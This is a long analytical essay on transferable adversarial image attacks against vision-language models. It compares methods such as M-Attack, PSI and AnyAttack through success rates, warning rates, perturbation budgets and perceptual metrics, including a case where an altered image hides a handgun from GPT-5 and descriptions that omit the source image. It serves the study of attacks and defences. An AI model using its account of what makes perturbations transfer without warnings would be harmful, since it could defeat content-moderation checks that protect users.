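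This form of the attack has no target, so it can't show that a model identifies a chosen object that people can't see. It does weaken an argument for the faint-picture account. Huang and colleagues observe that as the pool of surrogates grows, the patterns become clearer to people and the attack becomes more successful. They judged clarity by eye, but if the observation holds, clear shapes can accompany better transfer even without a target. The clearer shapes in Zhao and colleagues' successful perturbations might likewise be a side effect of whatever makes a pattern work across encoders.

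The attack also has a targeted form that aims at a sentence instead of a photograph. With the pattern for "A great white shark flying over a bridge" added, LLaVA described an image of a city at night as "a shark is flying over a city". With the pool of 64, the target sentence ranked above every ordinary class label in 80.4% of cases on average, and in 57.2% on ImageNet, which has a much longer list of labels. A universal pattern can't depend on the edges of any one photograph, so whatever evokes the shark has to be in the pattern.

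These targeted patterns also appear to be visible. Huang and colleagues blurred some of them before printing because they contained offensive or sensitive content, which suggests that the content was recognizable. Like other amplified figures, the printed patterns are weak evidence of what people would see in the altered photographs.

### Victims trained to ignore small changes

Testing on adversarially trained victims is another way to examine what an attack relies on. If a perturbation works only through non-robust features, an encoder trained not to use those features should resist it.

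X-Transfer's untargeted patterns behaved roughly this way, lowering accuracy by only 13.4% on FARE and 6.6% on TeCoA. These are two versions of CLIP trained to withstand changes of up to 2 levels, while the attack made changes of up to 12. The building-like shapes were presumably just as visible to people in these tests, so the shapes alone probably don't explain the large drops on ordinary encoders. The robust encoders may still have recognised the original photograph through the overlay, as a person would.

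Targeted attacks fared differently in a test by Yao and colleagues, which compared MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, with a version of BLIP-2 whose encoder was trained to withstand changes of 4 levels.

| Attack | ASR on MiniGPT-4 | ASR on the robust victim |
|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 8.9% | 0.3% |
| AnyAttack | 33.2% | 11.6% |
| M-Attack | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| PSI | 85.1% | 64.3% |

M-Attack kept almost two thirds of its success, which suggests much of what it adds to a picture is fairly robust. Since robust features often look meaningful, this is some of the better indirect evidence for the faint-picture account. It isn't proof, because M-Attack's budget of 16 levels is four times what the robust encoder was trained against, and fragile cues may work again at that strength. The robust encoder also descends from CLIP, as do the surrogates.

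### Noise that works best on its own encoder

VEAttack looks at first like the opposite of X-Transfer. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe its perturbations as free of semantic artefacts. In their comparison, AnyAttack and FOA-Attack leave the outlines of fruit on a green leaf, and M-Attack leaves word-like shapes in a sky. VEAttack's image looks almost the same as the original, and its perturbation looks like unstructured noise when amplified.

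The attack pushes the encoder's values for each patch away from the originals. At a budget of 4 levels, it lowered the average caption score of three open models by 94.5%. Models can fail badly even when a person can't see anything meaningful added to the image.

However, the attacker in VEAttack had access to the victim's own image encoder and lacked only the language model behind it, so this was not a transfer attack in the usual sense. VEAttack is also untargeted. Destroying the information that a picture shows a piano may need no recognisable shape, but making a model say "horse" requires adding something specific.

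The visual comparison is uneven too. The average L2 distance between original and altered pictures was 4.4 for VEAttack and 15.3 for M-Attack, which for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels means root mean square changes of about 3 and 10 levels. VEAttack's pictures might look cleaner mainly because it changes them less.

VEAttack did much worse when Mei and colleagues tested it on unfamiliar encoders. They raised the budget to 16 levels and recorded the caption score, which is higher when a caption agrees with human-written ones.

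| Surrogate encoder | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

With ordinary CLIP as the surrogate, the score fell by only about 5% on Qwen-VL and 6% on mPLUG-Owl2. With FARE, it fell by 27% and 33%. This extends Springer and colleagues' finding about robust surrogates to recent vision-language models, but only for untargeted attacks and with more heavily trained surrogates.

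Mei and colleagues suggest that a robust encoder is insensitive to small, fine noise, so the attack has to make more generally destructive changes. Their claim about unstructured noise doesn't clearly extend to the perturbations made with FARE, which are the most likely to contain visible shapes, given what is known about robust features. Comparing the FARE and CLIP perturbations at the same budget could show whether better transfer and visible structure occur together here as well.

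Some of their other results count against a broad version of the shared-vulnerability account, because some encoders were easy to fool but not with the same patterns. When they computed perturbations on Qwen-VL's own encoder, Qwen-VL's caption score fell to 19.3, but mPLUG-Owl2 still scored 128.3 and LLaVA 119.4, close to normal. Attacks computed on mPLUG-Owl2's encoder also failed to transfer.

### Target textures that pass for real detail

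PSI comes closest to a clear case of transfer without a visible target, because it is a targeted attack that transfers to commercial models. Yao and colleagues say that its altered images contain no perceptible artefacts. If people also could not see the target in those images, PSI's high success rate on GPT-5 would be strong evidence of such transfer.

A lack of noticeable artefacts doesn't establish that transfer occurs without a visible target, because people could see the target without realising that the image had been altered. Someone glancing at the altered shoes might take PSI's giraffe-like patterns for the grain of the leather, but still say "giraffe" if asked what animal the leather reminded them of.

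The computed measures that Yao and colleagues report can't distinguish these possibilities, because they don't measure whether the change to a picture resembles a giraffe. PSI's pictures are much cleaner than M-Attack's according to BRISQUE, an image quality score that needs no original for comparison (22 against 48, where lower is better). But they are almost as far from their sources according to LPIPS, which compares each picture with its original (0.192 against 0.209).

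After DiffPure, PSI also succeeds more often on GPT-5 than FOA-Attack, at 34.2% compared with 19.7%. This fits the idea that PSI's changes resemble natural image detail, although a perturbation built with one diffusion model may have an advantage against cleaning by another. Only asking people to name the target in PSI's images would show whether it is visible.

### Averaging away the noise

A perturbation can look like static and still contain something recognisable. Menn and colleagues suspected that such content is hidden because each network adds its own noise and has learned only some of the features that people use. They therefore averaged perturbations of the same picture from 270 classifiers. They gave each classifier ten copies of the picture with slightly different random noise, which produced 2,700 perturbations per picture.

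The averaging works as it does for crops in M-Attack-V2. If the network-specific part of each perturbation were five times as long as the part shared by all the networks, a single perturbation would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to the shared part. If the network-specific parts were also unrelated to each other, averaging over 270 networks would raise this to about 0.96, so a shape hidden in every single perturbation would dominate the average.

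Recognisable shapes emerged in the averaged perturbations. In untargeted attacks, they looked like inverted versions of the object in the original picture, such as the outline of a shark. Adding them to the picture lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object, which Menn and colleagues call the masking effect. The shapes also appeared without the added random noise, and with attacks that don't use gradients.

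Twelve people looked at each amplified average from one of the attacks and chose the original object from a list of 20. They were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The researchers excluded the best and worst participant in each group from this figure. VGG-16, a classifier not used to make the perturbations, identified 56.0% of these averages but only 5.5% of the perturbations from a single network.

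The averaged perturbations were also much stronger attacks. At a budget of about 5 levels, perturbations from one network lowered the average accuracy of four test classifiers from 81.8% to 63.3%, while the averaged ones lowered it to 13.2%. The features shared across networks were therefore both easier for people to recognise and more effective on other networks. This is the best evidence that a perturbation can be both recognisable and transferable, although people saw the amplified perturbation on its own and chose from a list.

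In targeted attacks, the averaged perturbations added features of the target, which Menn and colleagues call the generation effect. A Siamese cat altered towards "tiger" gained orange fur, stronger stripes and orange eyes. A hen altered towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. These changes were subtler than the masking effect. The researchers deliberately chose pairs of similar animals. For very different pairs, such as a car and a snake, each network added different features in different places, and averaging cancelled them out.

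A piano and a horse are at least as different as a car and a snake, so the generation effect may not apply directly to the piano. M-Attack avoids part of the problem because it computes a single perturbation on several encoders at once, so the solution has to work for all of them. Its target is also a specific photograph, which leaves less room for the encoders to differ than the general concept of a horse would.

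If targeted attacks also involve some masking, that could help explain why victim models sometimes leave out the piano. At ±16, masking could darken the white keys from 230 to 214 and lighten the black ones from 30 to 46. Their contrast in stored values would fall from 77% to 65%, but a person would still see the keys clearly. An encoder might respond more strongly to the change, but Menn and colleagues report masking mainly for untargeted attacks, so this explanation is speculative.

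### Whether the recognisable features cause the error

Menn and colleagues then tested whether the recognisable features are what fools the networks. They split each averaged perturbation along the object's outline. The part inside the outline, applied alone, lowered the four classifiers' accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The part outside lowered it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though the background covered more of the picture. Strengthening the background part had little further effect. In a version of the experiment without added random noise, raising the budget to about 25 levels left accuracy at 61.4% or more for the background part but lowered it to 11.3% for the object part.

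The test shows where a perturbation does damage, but not which pattern causes it. Menn and colleagues counted everything inside the outline as a human-identifiable feature, including any noise that remained there. A classifier has to use the shark's pixels to recognise it, so meaningless noise on the shark would probably also do more harm than noise on the water. They could have checked this by scrambling the perturbation inside the outline. If the scrambled version did much less damage, the shape of the pattern would be the likely cause.

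They ran this test only on untargeted attacks. Running it on the piano would be harder because the recognisable horse must be separated from the rest of the perturbation, and the source photograph has no horse outline to follow. Viewers could mark where they see a horse. The researcher could then apply only the marked region, only the remainder, or a scrambled copy of the marked region, and count how often the victim model classifies the result as a horse.

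### A pattern can be both shared and visible

Whether models share a pattern is separate from whether people can see it, and a perturbation may contain patterns with any combination of these properties. Much of the apparent conflict between the two accounts comes from treating "shared by models" as if it meant "invisible to people".

| | People can recognise it | People cannot recognise it |
|---|---|---|
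| Other models respond to it | A faint horse's head or patch of coat | A fine texture that is common in photographs of horses |
| Only the surrogate responds to it | A horse-like shape at a scale that other models miss | A pattern that depends on one encoder's patch borders |

Transfer can come only from the top row. In their strict forms, the faint-picture account attributes it to the top left cell and the shared-vulnerability account to the top right. The two accounts exclude each other only in these forms. Ilyas and colleagues' argument applies to either cell, because a horse's head predicts the label "horse" at least as well as an obscure texture does. Menn and colleagues' averages show that people can recognise the part networks share, at least in some cases involving classifiers. X-Transfer's results on CIFAR-100 suggest that a visible shape can also differ considerably from the cue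 a model responds to within the same pattern.

Both accounts can be true of the same part of an image. Someone might see a faint horse's head on the piano lid and still say that the picture shows a piano, while the victim model labels it only as a horse. The faint-picture account would then be right that a horse is visible, and the shared-vulnerability account that models give it more weight than people do.

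## Whether reporting a faint target is a mistake

If people see a piano with a faint horse over it in the altered photograph, a model's answer that includes the horse describes something they can see too. Whether the answer is a mistake depends on what the model was asked and on what the answer says about the piano.

No image has a single correct description, so a definition of model error has to start from what many people would say if they saw the same altered image and received the same request as the model. The model makes an error if it leaves out something that nearly all of them would mention, or includes something that hardly any of them would. The table applies this definition to four possible answers.

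| Answer | Describe the image | Name its main subject | List everything in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A piano | acceptable | correct | error |
| A piano with a faint horse over it | correct | correct | correct |
| A horse, with some artefacts | error | error | error |
| A horse | error | error | error |

"A piano" is an acceptable description because people often leave out minor details, such as a reflection in a shop window. It is an error only when someone has asked for everything in the image.

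The answer "a horse, with some artefacts" would mislead a reader into imagining a damaged photograph of a horse, when the image is a clear photograph of a piano with a weak pattern on it. It is still less harmful than "a horse", because the mention of artefacts gives the reader a reason to check.

All this assumes that people can name the horse. If they can't, "a piano" is the right answer to all three requests, and "a piano with a faint horse over it" describes something people don't see.

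### A visible horse and a missing piano

One could argue that a visible target removes the vulnerability. Adversarial images matter because people and models see different things in them. If the target is a horse and people can see it too, that difference disappears, and the attacker has just drawn a horse. Nobody would call it a security flaw if a model transcribed a translucent watermark. On this view, a high success rate mostly shows that models are good at detecting faint pictures.

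The argument holds for some tests. If the question is "Is there a horse in this image?" and people can see one, "yes" is correct. A visible horse also contradicts any claim that the perturbation is imperceptible.

But it doesn't justify the answer "a horse", because an image can contain a horse without being a picture of one. The piano has far more contrast than the horse, and in the experiments with altered animal photographs, people usually still chose the original animal. A model that reports only the faint horse leaves out what people treat as the subject of the image.

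A model can also do harm by leaving out the source. Yao and colleagues show an altered image in which GPT-5 fails to recognise a handgun. A website that used the model to screen uploads would miss a gun that any human moderator would notice, and this would be a mistake even if the target were faintly visible.

The word limit doesn't convincingly explain why a description would leave out the piano. Yao and colleagues ask for a description in 30 words, and "a grand piano with a faint horse over it" uses nine.

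When a model describes the image as "a horse", asking it whether there is also a piano could show how serious the omission is. If it answers yes, it detected both objects but described the image badly. If it answers no, the attack kept it from detecting the piano. The white-box attack by Zhang and colleagues sometimes produced a "no", but tests of transfer attacks on commercial models rarely include the question.

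### Answers that count as successes

Attack success rates don't distinguish between the four answers, because a judged similarity of only 0.3 to the target's description counts as success. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, the judge is told to give 0.5 to 0.7 to texts that are about the same subject but have missing details. The judge can also give a high score when one text contains extra information, as long as it doesn't contradict the other.

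Under these instructions, "a piano with a faint horse over it" can pass when the target description is "a brown horse grazing in a green field", because both mention a horse and the judge could treat the piano as extra information. Yao and colleagues confirm that they intend this, since their less strict measure accepts any output that contains the target concept. The best of the four answers can therefore count as a successful attack. The researchers don't report how often this happens.

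Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy define success more strictly, as describing the target's content rather than the source's. In practice, they also use a similarity threshold of 0.3, without checking whether the description mentions the source. Their pure transfer attack had a success rate of 93% on GPT-5, but an average similarity of only 0.54.

The automatic scores also showed 93.7% agreement with human judgments on 300 samples. This supports the judge's reading of the descriptions, but the judge would have to be asked a different question to determine whether an answer is wrong about the image.

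The ASR of 73.8% includes answers that name both pictures, answers that only share the target's theme and answers with a warning, so it is closer to an upper limit on how often the model answered "a horse".

### Successes with a warning

Yao and colleagues measured the effect of warnings separately, using a stealthy attack success rate. For this rate, the judge first checks the victim's description for any hint that the image is adversarial, including words such as "overlay", "artifact", "perturbed" or "noise pattern", and scores the description 0 if it finds one. Subtracting the stealthy rate from the ordinary ASR, then dividing by the ordinary ASR, gives the share of successes in which the description included a warning. For M-Attack on GPT-5, this is (73.8 − 54.5) / 73.8, or about 26%.

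| Attack | ASR on GPT-5 | ASR without warned successes | Warned share, GPT-5 | Warned share, Gemini-2.5 | Warned share, Grok-4 | Warned share, Claude-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 73.8% | 54.5% | 26% | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| AnyAttack | 24.5% | 11.2% | 54% | 34% | 27% | 44% |
| PSI | 78.6% | 62.8% | 20% | 6% | 8% | 30% |

AnyAttack has the highest share of successes that came with a warning on every model, which fits the finding that its images look the most altered to people. On GPT-5, that share was more than half. Most successes of M-Attack and PSI came without a warning on all four models.

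A warned success can be a correct answer. "A piano with a faint horse overlaid on it" is a good description and "a horse, with some artefacts" is an error, but both would probably count as warned because each contains a form of one of the warning words. The answers without a warning are also mixed. "A horse standing beside a grand piano" mentions both pictures but describes a scene that nobody would see in the image.

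Counting warned successes can change which attack looks better. PSI includes a step that carries details of the source photograph through the diffusion process. Removing this step raised PSI's ASR on GPT-5 from 78.6% to 81.0%, but lowered the rate excluding warned successes from 62.8% to 57.0%.

The warnings may also have little to do with the faint horse. When Yao and colleagues blurred the altered images slightly, the share that drew warnings from GPT-5 fell from 20% to 7% for PSI and from 25% to 18% for FOA-Attack, though most of the attacks still succeeded. A slight blur removes fine texture but should leave a broad, faint shape in place, so texture probably triggered many of the warnings. The comparison is rough because the blur also changed which attacks succeeded.

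### Noticing a problem without correcting the answer

Models can flag many more manipulated images than they warn about unprompted. When Yao and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly about signs of manipulation, it flagged 97% of M-Attack's images and none of the clean ones. But when GPT-5 was asked only for a description, just 26% of M-Attack's successes contained a warning.

Claude-3.5 shows the opposite pattern. It flagged none of PSI's images when asked directly, but 30% of PSI's successes on it count as warned. One likely reason is that the direct test counted an image as adversarial only if the model put the probability above 0.8. Words like "overlay" and "artifact" also have innocent uses, such as describing a museum display. PSI succeeded on only 21.8% of images with this model, so the 30% is based on relatively few answers.

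Extra reasoning doesn't reliably correct the answer either. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on OpenAI's o3, which reasons in steps before answering and can zoom in on parts of an image. The attack succeeded in 98% of cases, although only 23% of the answers contained every keyword. In some examples, o3's output mentions something unusual, and one response includes the word "glitchy". In another, o3 marks the centre of the image as uncertain and zooms in on it, but its final answer still resembles the target. The examples don't establish how often this happens.

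Zhao and colleagues explain that reasoning in text doesn't change the visual features that the model's encoder supplies. Zooming in gives the encoder a new view, but this may not help much. M-Attack and its successor optimise the perturbation on enlarged crops of the image, so zooming in may produce the kind of view on which the attack works.

More reasoning also made little difference on GPT-5. M-Attack succeeded in 98% of cases at the lowest reasoning setting and 93% at the highest, while M-Attack-V2 went from 100% to 99%. (These rates are well above the 73.8% that Yao and colleagues report for M-Attack on GPT-5, so the warned shares may not carry over to other test conditions.)

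Someone who reads only o3's final answer is in effect told "a horse, with some artefacts" if the word "glitchy" appears there, and just "a horse" if it appears only in the reasoning. Both answers are wrong when the piano is plain to see, but only the first warns the reader about the artefacts.

### Full answers from 2026 models

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy print complete answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 gave through their ordinary web interfaces. In one example, the source is a photograph of a dog and the target shows craft tools. Asked to "describe this image", Claude described leatherworking tools laid out on grass and mentioned neither a dog nor anything odd about the picture.

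Claude's answer is also surprisingly specific, listing shears, an awl, pieces of tan leather, a red or orange cord near the top and a green cutting mat in the upper left. Claude is unsure what one wooden-handled tool is, but expresses no doubt that the tools are there. A useful test would be to ask people whether they can make out a greenish rectangle in the upper left of the altered image. If they could, Claude's answer would at least partly describe a faint picture. If they saw nothing there, Claude would be reporting an object that people can't see.

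The printed answers to "What are the main visual contents of this image?" again list tools. This question asks for the most prominent things, so leaving out the dog is a clear error if people still see a dog. The faint-picture account could explain why the models mention tools, but it would also have to explain why they leave out the much stronger picture of the dog.

Another example suggests that models can mix the two pictures. The source shows a waterbird, and the target contains scissors. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the resulting content as a rusty metal object partly under water. The water probably comes from the bird photograph and the metal from the scissors. If so, the answer describes a scene that is in neither photograph and would be wrong for any of the three requests. It could still count as a success if the judge rated it similar enough to the target.

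These selected examples show that recent models can leave out the source entirely and give no warning, but they don't show how common such answers are.

### Failed attacks with wrong answers

Even when an attack fails, the model's answer may be wrong. The table gives the share of vague responses to failed attacks in the tests by Li and colleagues.

| Victim | SSA-CWA | AnyAttack | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
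| Gemini-2.0 | 75% | 76% | 45% |
| Claude-3.5 | 29% | 13% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 13% | 6% |

They summarise this as around 20% of responses, but the plain average of the nine figures is 32%. The figures differ widely between models, averaging 65% for Gemini-2.0 and about 16% for the other two.

Describing the altered piano as "an abstract, blurry image" would be an error, since people would easily recognise the piano, but "a piano with a slightly blurry texture" would be a good answer. The counts don't separate these two kinds of answer, so they can't show how many failed attacks still caused an error. For the same reason, subtracting the ASR from 100% doesn't give the share of correct answers.

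### Scoring a model against people's answers

A better score would compare the model's answer with what people report for the same altered image. At least 20 people who have seen neither the source nor the target would answer the same request as the model, with the same word limit. Different people would answer each request, because someone who had already been asked to list everything might look for a horse when asked to describe the image.

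The researcher would then sort the things people mention into three groups:

- **Required:** at least three quarters of the people mention it.
- **Unsupported:** people mention it no more often than when they see the same source altered towards a different target.
- **Optional:** everything in between.

A model makes an error if it leaves out something required or includes something unsupported. If it is asked for the main subject, its answer only has to match the one most people name. The cut-off of three quarters is a judgment call, and researchers should set it before collecting answers.

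The table shows the results of asking 20 people to describe the altered piano, assuming that all of them mention the piano and that nobody mentions a horse when the piano is altered towards a bicycle instead.

| Model's answer | 18 of 20 people mention a horse | 7 of 20 do | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A piano | error: horse missing | no error | no error |
| A piano with a faint horse over it | no error | no error | error: horse unsupported |
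| A horse | error: piano missing | error: piano missing | error: piano missing and horse unsupported |

"A horse" is an error in every column, but the reason depends on whether people also see the horse. If they do, the model has given a faint picture priority over a strong one, and if they don't, it has responded to something that people can't recognise. ASR counts both as successes. Counting missing sources and unsupported targets separately would show how much of an attack's success depends on each.

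An evaluation should separately count answers that include a warning. "A horse, with some artefacts" contains the same error as "a horse", but it would be safer in a system that sends answers with warnings to a human reviewer.

The researcher should also score the model on the unaltered photographs, because models sometimes misdescribe ordinary images. Only the additional errors on the altered images are due to the attack.

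For 100 altered images, the rule would require 2,000 human answers per request, plus those for the comparison images. Twenty people per image is enough for clear cases, but images near a cut-off would need more. If 7 of 20 people mention a horse, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%.

People's answers are not the right standard for every image. A model that reads near-black text on a black background is reporting something that somebody wrote, even if viewers miss it. The researcher should score such answers against a record of what the image contains. The altered piano is different because the attacker added no text or photograph of a horse. Whether the perturbation forms a picture of a horse depends on what people can recognise in it.

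## What equal budgets do and do not equalise

Papers usually compare attacks at ε = 16 and rank them by success rate. But ε limits only the largest change to any colour value, so attacks with the same budget may not be equally visible. One attack may change every value by the full 16 levels and another only a few, and the changes may look like static or like a recognisable object, such as a horse. A higher success rate at the same ε therefore does not necessarily mean a better method.

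### Three perturbations of four pixels

Take four grey pixels in a row and three perturbations that all have a largest change of 16.

| Changes to the four pixels | Largest change | Average change | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 16, −16, 16, −16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 16, 16, −16, −16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, which is 16 for the first row and 64 for the other two. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 16 for the first row and 32 for the others. Both norms grow with the number of pixels, so papers often report the average and root mean square (RMS) change instead, as the table does. Zhao and colleagues also divide by 255, so their ℓ2 value of 0.025 means an RMS change of 6.4 levels.

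The second and third rows are equal on every measure, but the second is a set of fine stripes and the third is a light area next to a dark one. If a model shrinks the picture by averaging neighbouring pairs of pixels, the stripes disappear (0, 0) and the two areas survive (16, −16). Many models resize their input. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), a benchmark of attacks on classifiers, gives the example of a victim model that resizes each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and then keeps only the central 224 by 224. Two perturbations with the same ε in the image file can therefore differ in strength after resizing.

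Three other measures try to come closer to what people notice:

- SSIM compares two pictures in small windows, looking at brightness, contrast and local pattern. Identical pictures score 1. A version called MS-SSIM repeats this at several scales.
- LPIPS runs both pictures through a neural network and compares its internal responses, weighted to agree with people's judgments of similarity. Identical pictures score 0.
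- BRISQUE looks only at the altered picture and estimates its quality from how the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies. Lower is better.

Researchers have combined such measures with ε since at least 2019, when *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales) used SSIM alongside a limit on the largest change.

### Bigger changes within the same limit

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, argued that some attacks transfer better partly because they change the picture more. They studied untargeted attacks on image classifiers at ε = 16. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes small steps within the budget, as M-Attack does, and produced an RMS change of about 7 levels. Versions that carry gradients forward from earlier steps reached about 12, and an attack that takes one full-sized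 step reached the maximum of 16.

The experiments used seven attacks that differ only in how they turn gradients into steps, with four surrogates and nine victims. When every attack stopped at the same level of success on the surrogate, the attacks that made larger RMS changes generally transferred better. Adding a reward for larger changes improved transfer in every case. When each attack instead stopped at an RMS change of about 15, almost all transferred equally well.

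The last result covers an extreme case. If no change can exceed 16 levels, an RMS of 15 requires the changes to average at least 14 levels in size. Nearly every colour value is close to its limit, so the attacks can differ almost only in whether they raise or lower each value.

Perturbation size also can't explain the large differences between targeted attacks on vision-language models. In Zhao and colleagues' tests at ε = 16, AttackVLM's RMS change was about 10.7 levels and M-Attack's was 9.4, but AttackVLM succeeded on GPT-6 Astra 2% of the time and M-Attack succeeded 40% of the time. The two attacks differ in much more than their step rule, since M-Attack uses random crops and several encoders.

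Reporting ℓ2, as Chen and colleagues suggest, is still useful because it shows where the size of a perturbation might matter. At ε = 16, M-Attack-V2's RMS change is about 11.2 levels, roughly a fifth more than M-Attack's. Zhao and colleagues say their attack uses more of the permitted range, so some of its advantage at that budget could come from larger changes.

Settings other than ε also affect success rates. M-Attack's success rate on Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 46% to 87% when Zhao and colleagues kept ε at 16 but quadrupled the step size. Adding two surrogates of other types raised M-Attack-V2's rate on GPT-6.1 Sol from 61% to 75%. In related work on classifiers, Wang and colleagues found signs that some earlier comparisons were unfair.

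### Comparing attacks at equal success

A different group, whose lead author is also called Zhao, benchmarked 23 transfer attacks on classifiers at ε = 16. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all the representative attacks in this benchmark were more perceptible than plain PGD on a range of perceptual metrics. The group also concluded that a single ε is not enough to compare visibility fairly. The results seem to suggest that attackers have to accept more visible changes to get better transfer.

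Dai and colleagues disagree because PGD succeeded only 32% of the time at ε = 16 in their tests, while the attacks it was compared with succeeded far more often. They varied ε from 2 to 32 and compared the attacks at equal success rates instead. The stronger attacks reached 32% at much smaller budgets than PGD, and their images at those budgets scored better on the metrics than PGD's.

Their results at ε = 16 also show that the metrics can disagree. The table gives four of the seven attacks they tested. NIQE, like BRISQUE, is computed from the altered picture alone.

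| Attack at ε = 16 | ASR | LPIPS (lower is better) | MS-SSIM (higher is better) | NIQE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32% | 0.155 | 0.953 | 8.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 43% | 0.289 | 0.923 | 13.1 |
| MDCSMEF | 81% | 0.214 | 0.933 | 7.1 |
| OPS | 96% | 0.293 | 0.879 | 6.8 |

PGD's images are the cleanest according to LPIPS and MS-SSIM, but OPS's are the cleanest according to NIQE. MDCSMEF scores better than MI-FGSM on all three metrics and succeeds almost twice as often, so better transfer doesn't always come with worse image-quality scores at a fixed budget.

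Dai and colleagues added a penalty that discourages attacks from pushing colour values to the limit. For MI-FGSM at ε = 16, this lowered LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198, while the success rate rose slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. In most of their tests, the largest change equalled the full budget with or without the penalty. They think the penalty helps by reducing the number of values at the limit.

With this penalty, OPS also did better than attacks designed to be stealthy. At a success rate of about 63%, its LPIPS was 0.042, compared with 0.156 for CAME and 0.320 for PS Attack. A strong attack with a small budget can evidently alter a picture less than a stealthy attack with a large budget.

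These findings may not carry over to the altered piano. The attacks are untargeted, so nothing has to resemble a horse. The success rates are also averages that include the surrogate, which makes them higher than pure transfer rates. Dai and colleagues did not show the images to people, and they name human studies as the natural next step. Their method of comparing attacks at equal success is still useful for targeted attacks.

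### M-Attack-V2 at smaller budgets

Zhao and colleagues ran five attacks at three budgets on 100 image pairs. Their results for three of the attacks allow a rough comparison at equal success.

| Attack | ε | ℓ2 (divided by 255) | ASR on GPT-6 Astra | ASR on Gemini 3.8 Flash | ASR on Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 0.014 | 13% | 20% | 57% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 8 | 0.025 | 44% | 69% | 98% |
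| M-Attack-V2 | 16 | 0.044 | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| M-Attack | 4 | 0.011 | 4% | 9% | 24% |
| M-Attack | 8 | 0.020 | 23% | 47% | 75% |
| M-Attack | 16 | 0.037 | 40% | 88% | 95% |
| AnyAttack | 4 | 0.015 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| AnyAttack | 8 | 0.030 | 3% | 9% | 9% |
| AnyAttack | 16 | 0.057 | 28% | 34% | 49% |

The paper's main results give 60% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra at ε = 16, but this table gives 68%. GPT-6 Luna has a similar mismatch. Comparing the 60% with this table's results at smaller budgets would understate the effect of ε in this experiment.

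On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2 at ε = 8 had a success rate of 44%, against 40% for M-Attack at ε = 16. That difference of four images in 100 could easily be chance, but M-Attack-V2 used half the maximum pixel change and about two thirds of the RMS change, so larger changes can't be the main reason for its advantage on this model. AnyAttack succeeded only 28% of the time, with more than twice the RMS change of M-Attack-V2 at ε = 8.

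How much budget a better method saves depends on the victim. M-Attack-V2 at half the budget also matched M-Attack on Grok 4.7 (98% against 95%) but fell well short on Gemini 3.8 Flash (69% against 88%).

The most extreme comparison is on Grok 4.7, where M-Attack-V2 succeeded 57% of the time at ε = 4, more often than AnyAttack did at ε = 16, with an RMS change a quarter as large (3.6 levels against 14.5). A horse drawn at ±4 would be very hard to see in a detailed photograph of a piano, so the images at ε = 4 are good candidates for transfer without a visible target, though people would have to confirm that they can't see it. Grok's descriptions were also often loose, and only 15% contained every keyword.

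### Rankings that depend on the budget

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, tested 59 attacks on classifiers and report that four transfer attacks (FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA) need a larger budget than others to be effective. These four attacks aim for perturbations with meaningful content, rather than irregular noise that only makes the classifier's answer worse.

A plausible reason is that a model responds to a feature such as an animal's outline only above a certain contrast, whereas scattered noise may have some effect even when weak. An attack that relies on such features could then rank last at ε = 4 and first at ε = 16. A paper that tested only one of these budgets would misrepresent both kinds of attack.

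AnyAttack, which adds an outline of the target in some published examples, fits this pattern. Its success rate on Grok 4.7 rose from 9% to 49% when ε doubled from 8 to 16. On GPT-6 Astra, it even changed places with SSA-CWA:

| Attack | ASR at ε = 4 | ASR at ε = 8 | ASR at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 4% | 2% | 11% |
| AnyAttack | 0% | 3% | 28% |

The change of rank is weak evidence by itself. At ε = 4, SSA-CWA succeeded on four images out of 100 and AnyAttack on none, but even AttackVLM, which almost never transfers, succeeded on two. AnyAttack's lead at ε = 16 is much more convincing.

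M-Attack-V2 worked on more than half of the pairs at ε = 4 on Grok 4.7, so target-like patterns don't always need a large budget. If the faint-picture account is right, a victim model should start reporting the target at about the budget where people start to recognise it. This could explain AnyAttack's jump between ε = 8 and ε = 16, but checking would require testing whether people recognise the target at each budget.

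An equal budget can also be so large that both attacks almost always succeed, which hides the difference between them. M-Attack-V2 and M-Attack both succeeded on at least 95% of pairs on Grok 4.7 at ε = 16, so a test at that budget alone would make them look nearly equal. At ε = 4, M-Attack-V2 succeeded more than twice as often as M-Attack.

### More distortion without more transfer

PSI limits each small change during the diffusion process but has no overall ε to limit the total change to the picture, so Yao and colleagues use LPIPS and BRISQUE to compare it with other attacks. The table sorts their eight attacks from most to least distortion, as measured by LPIPS.

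| Attack | LPIPS | BRISQUE | ASR on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.478 | 68.3 | 24.5% |
| AttackVLM | 0.262 | 53.9 | 3.0% |
| Chain-of-Attack | 0.258 | 55.6 | 9.6% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.243 | 57.1 | 4.2% |
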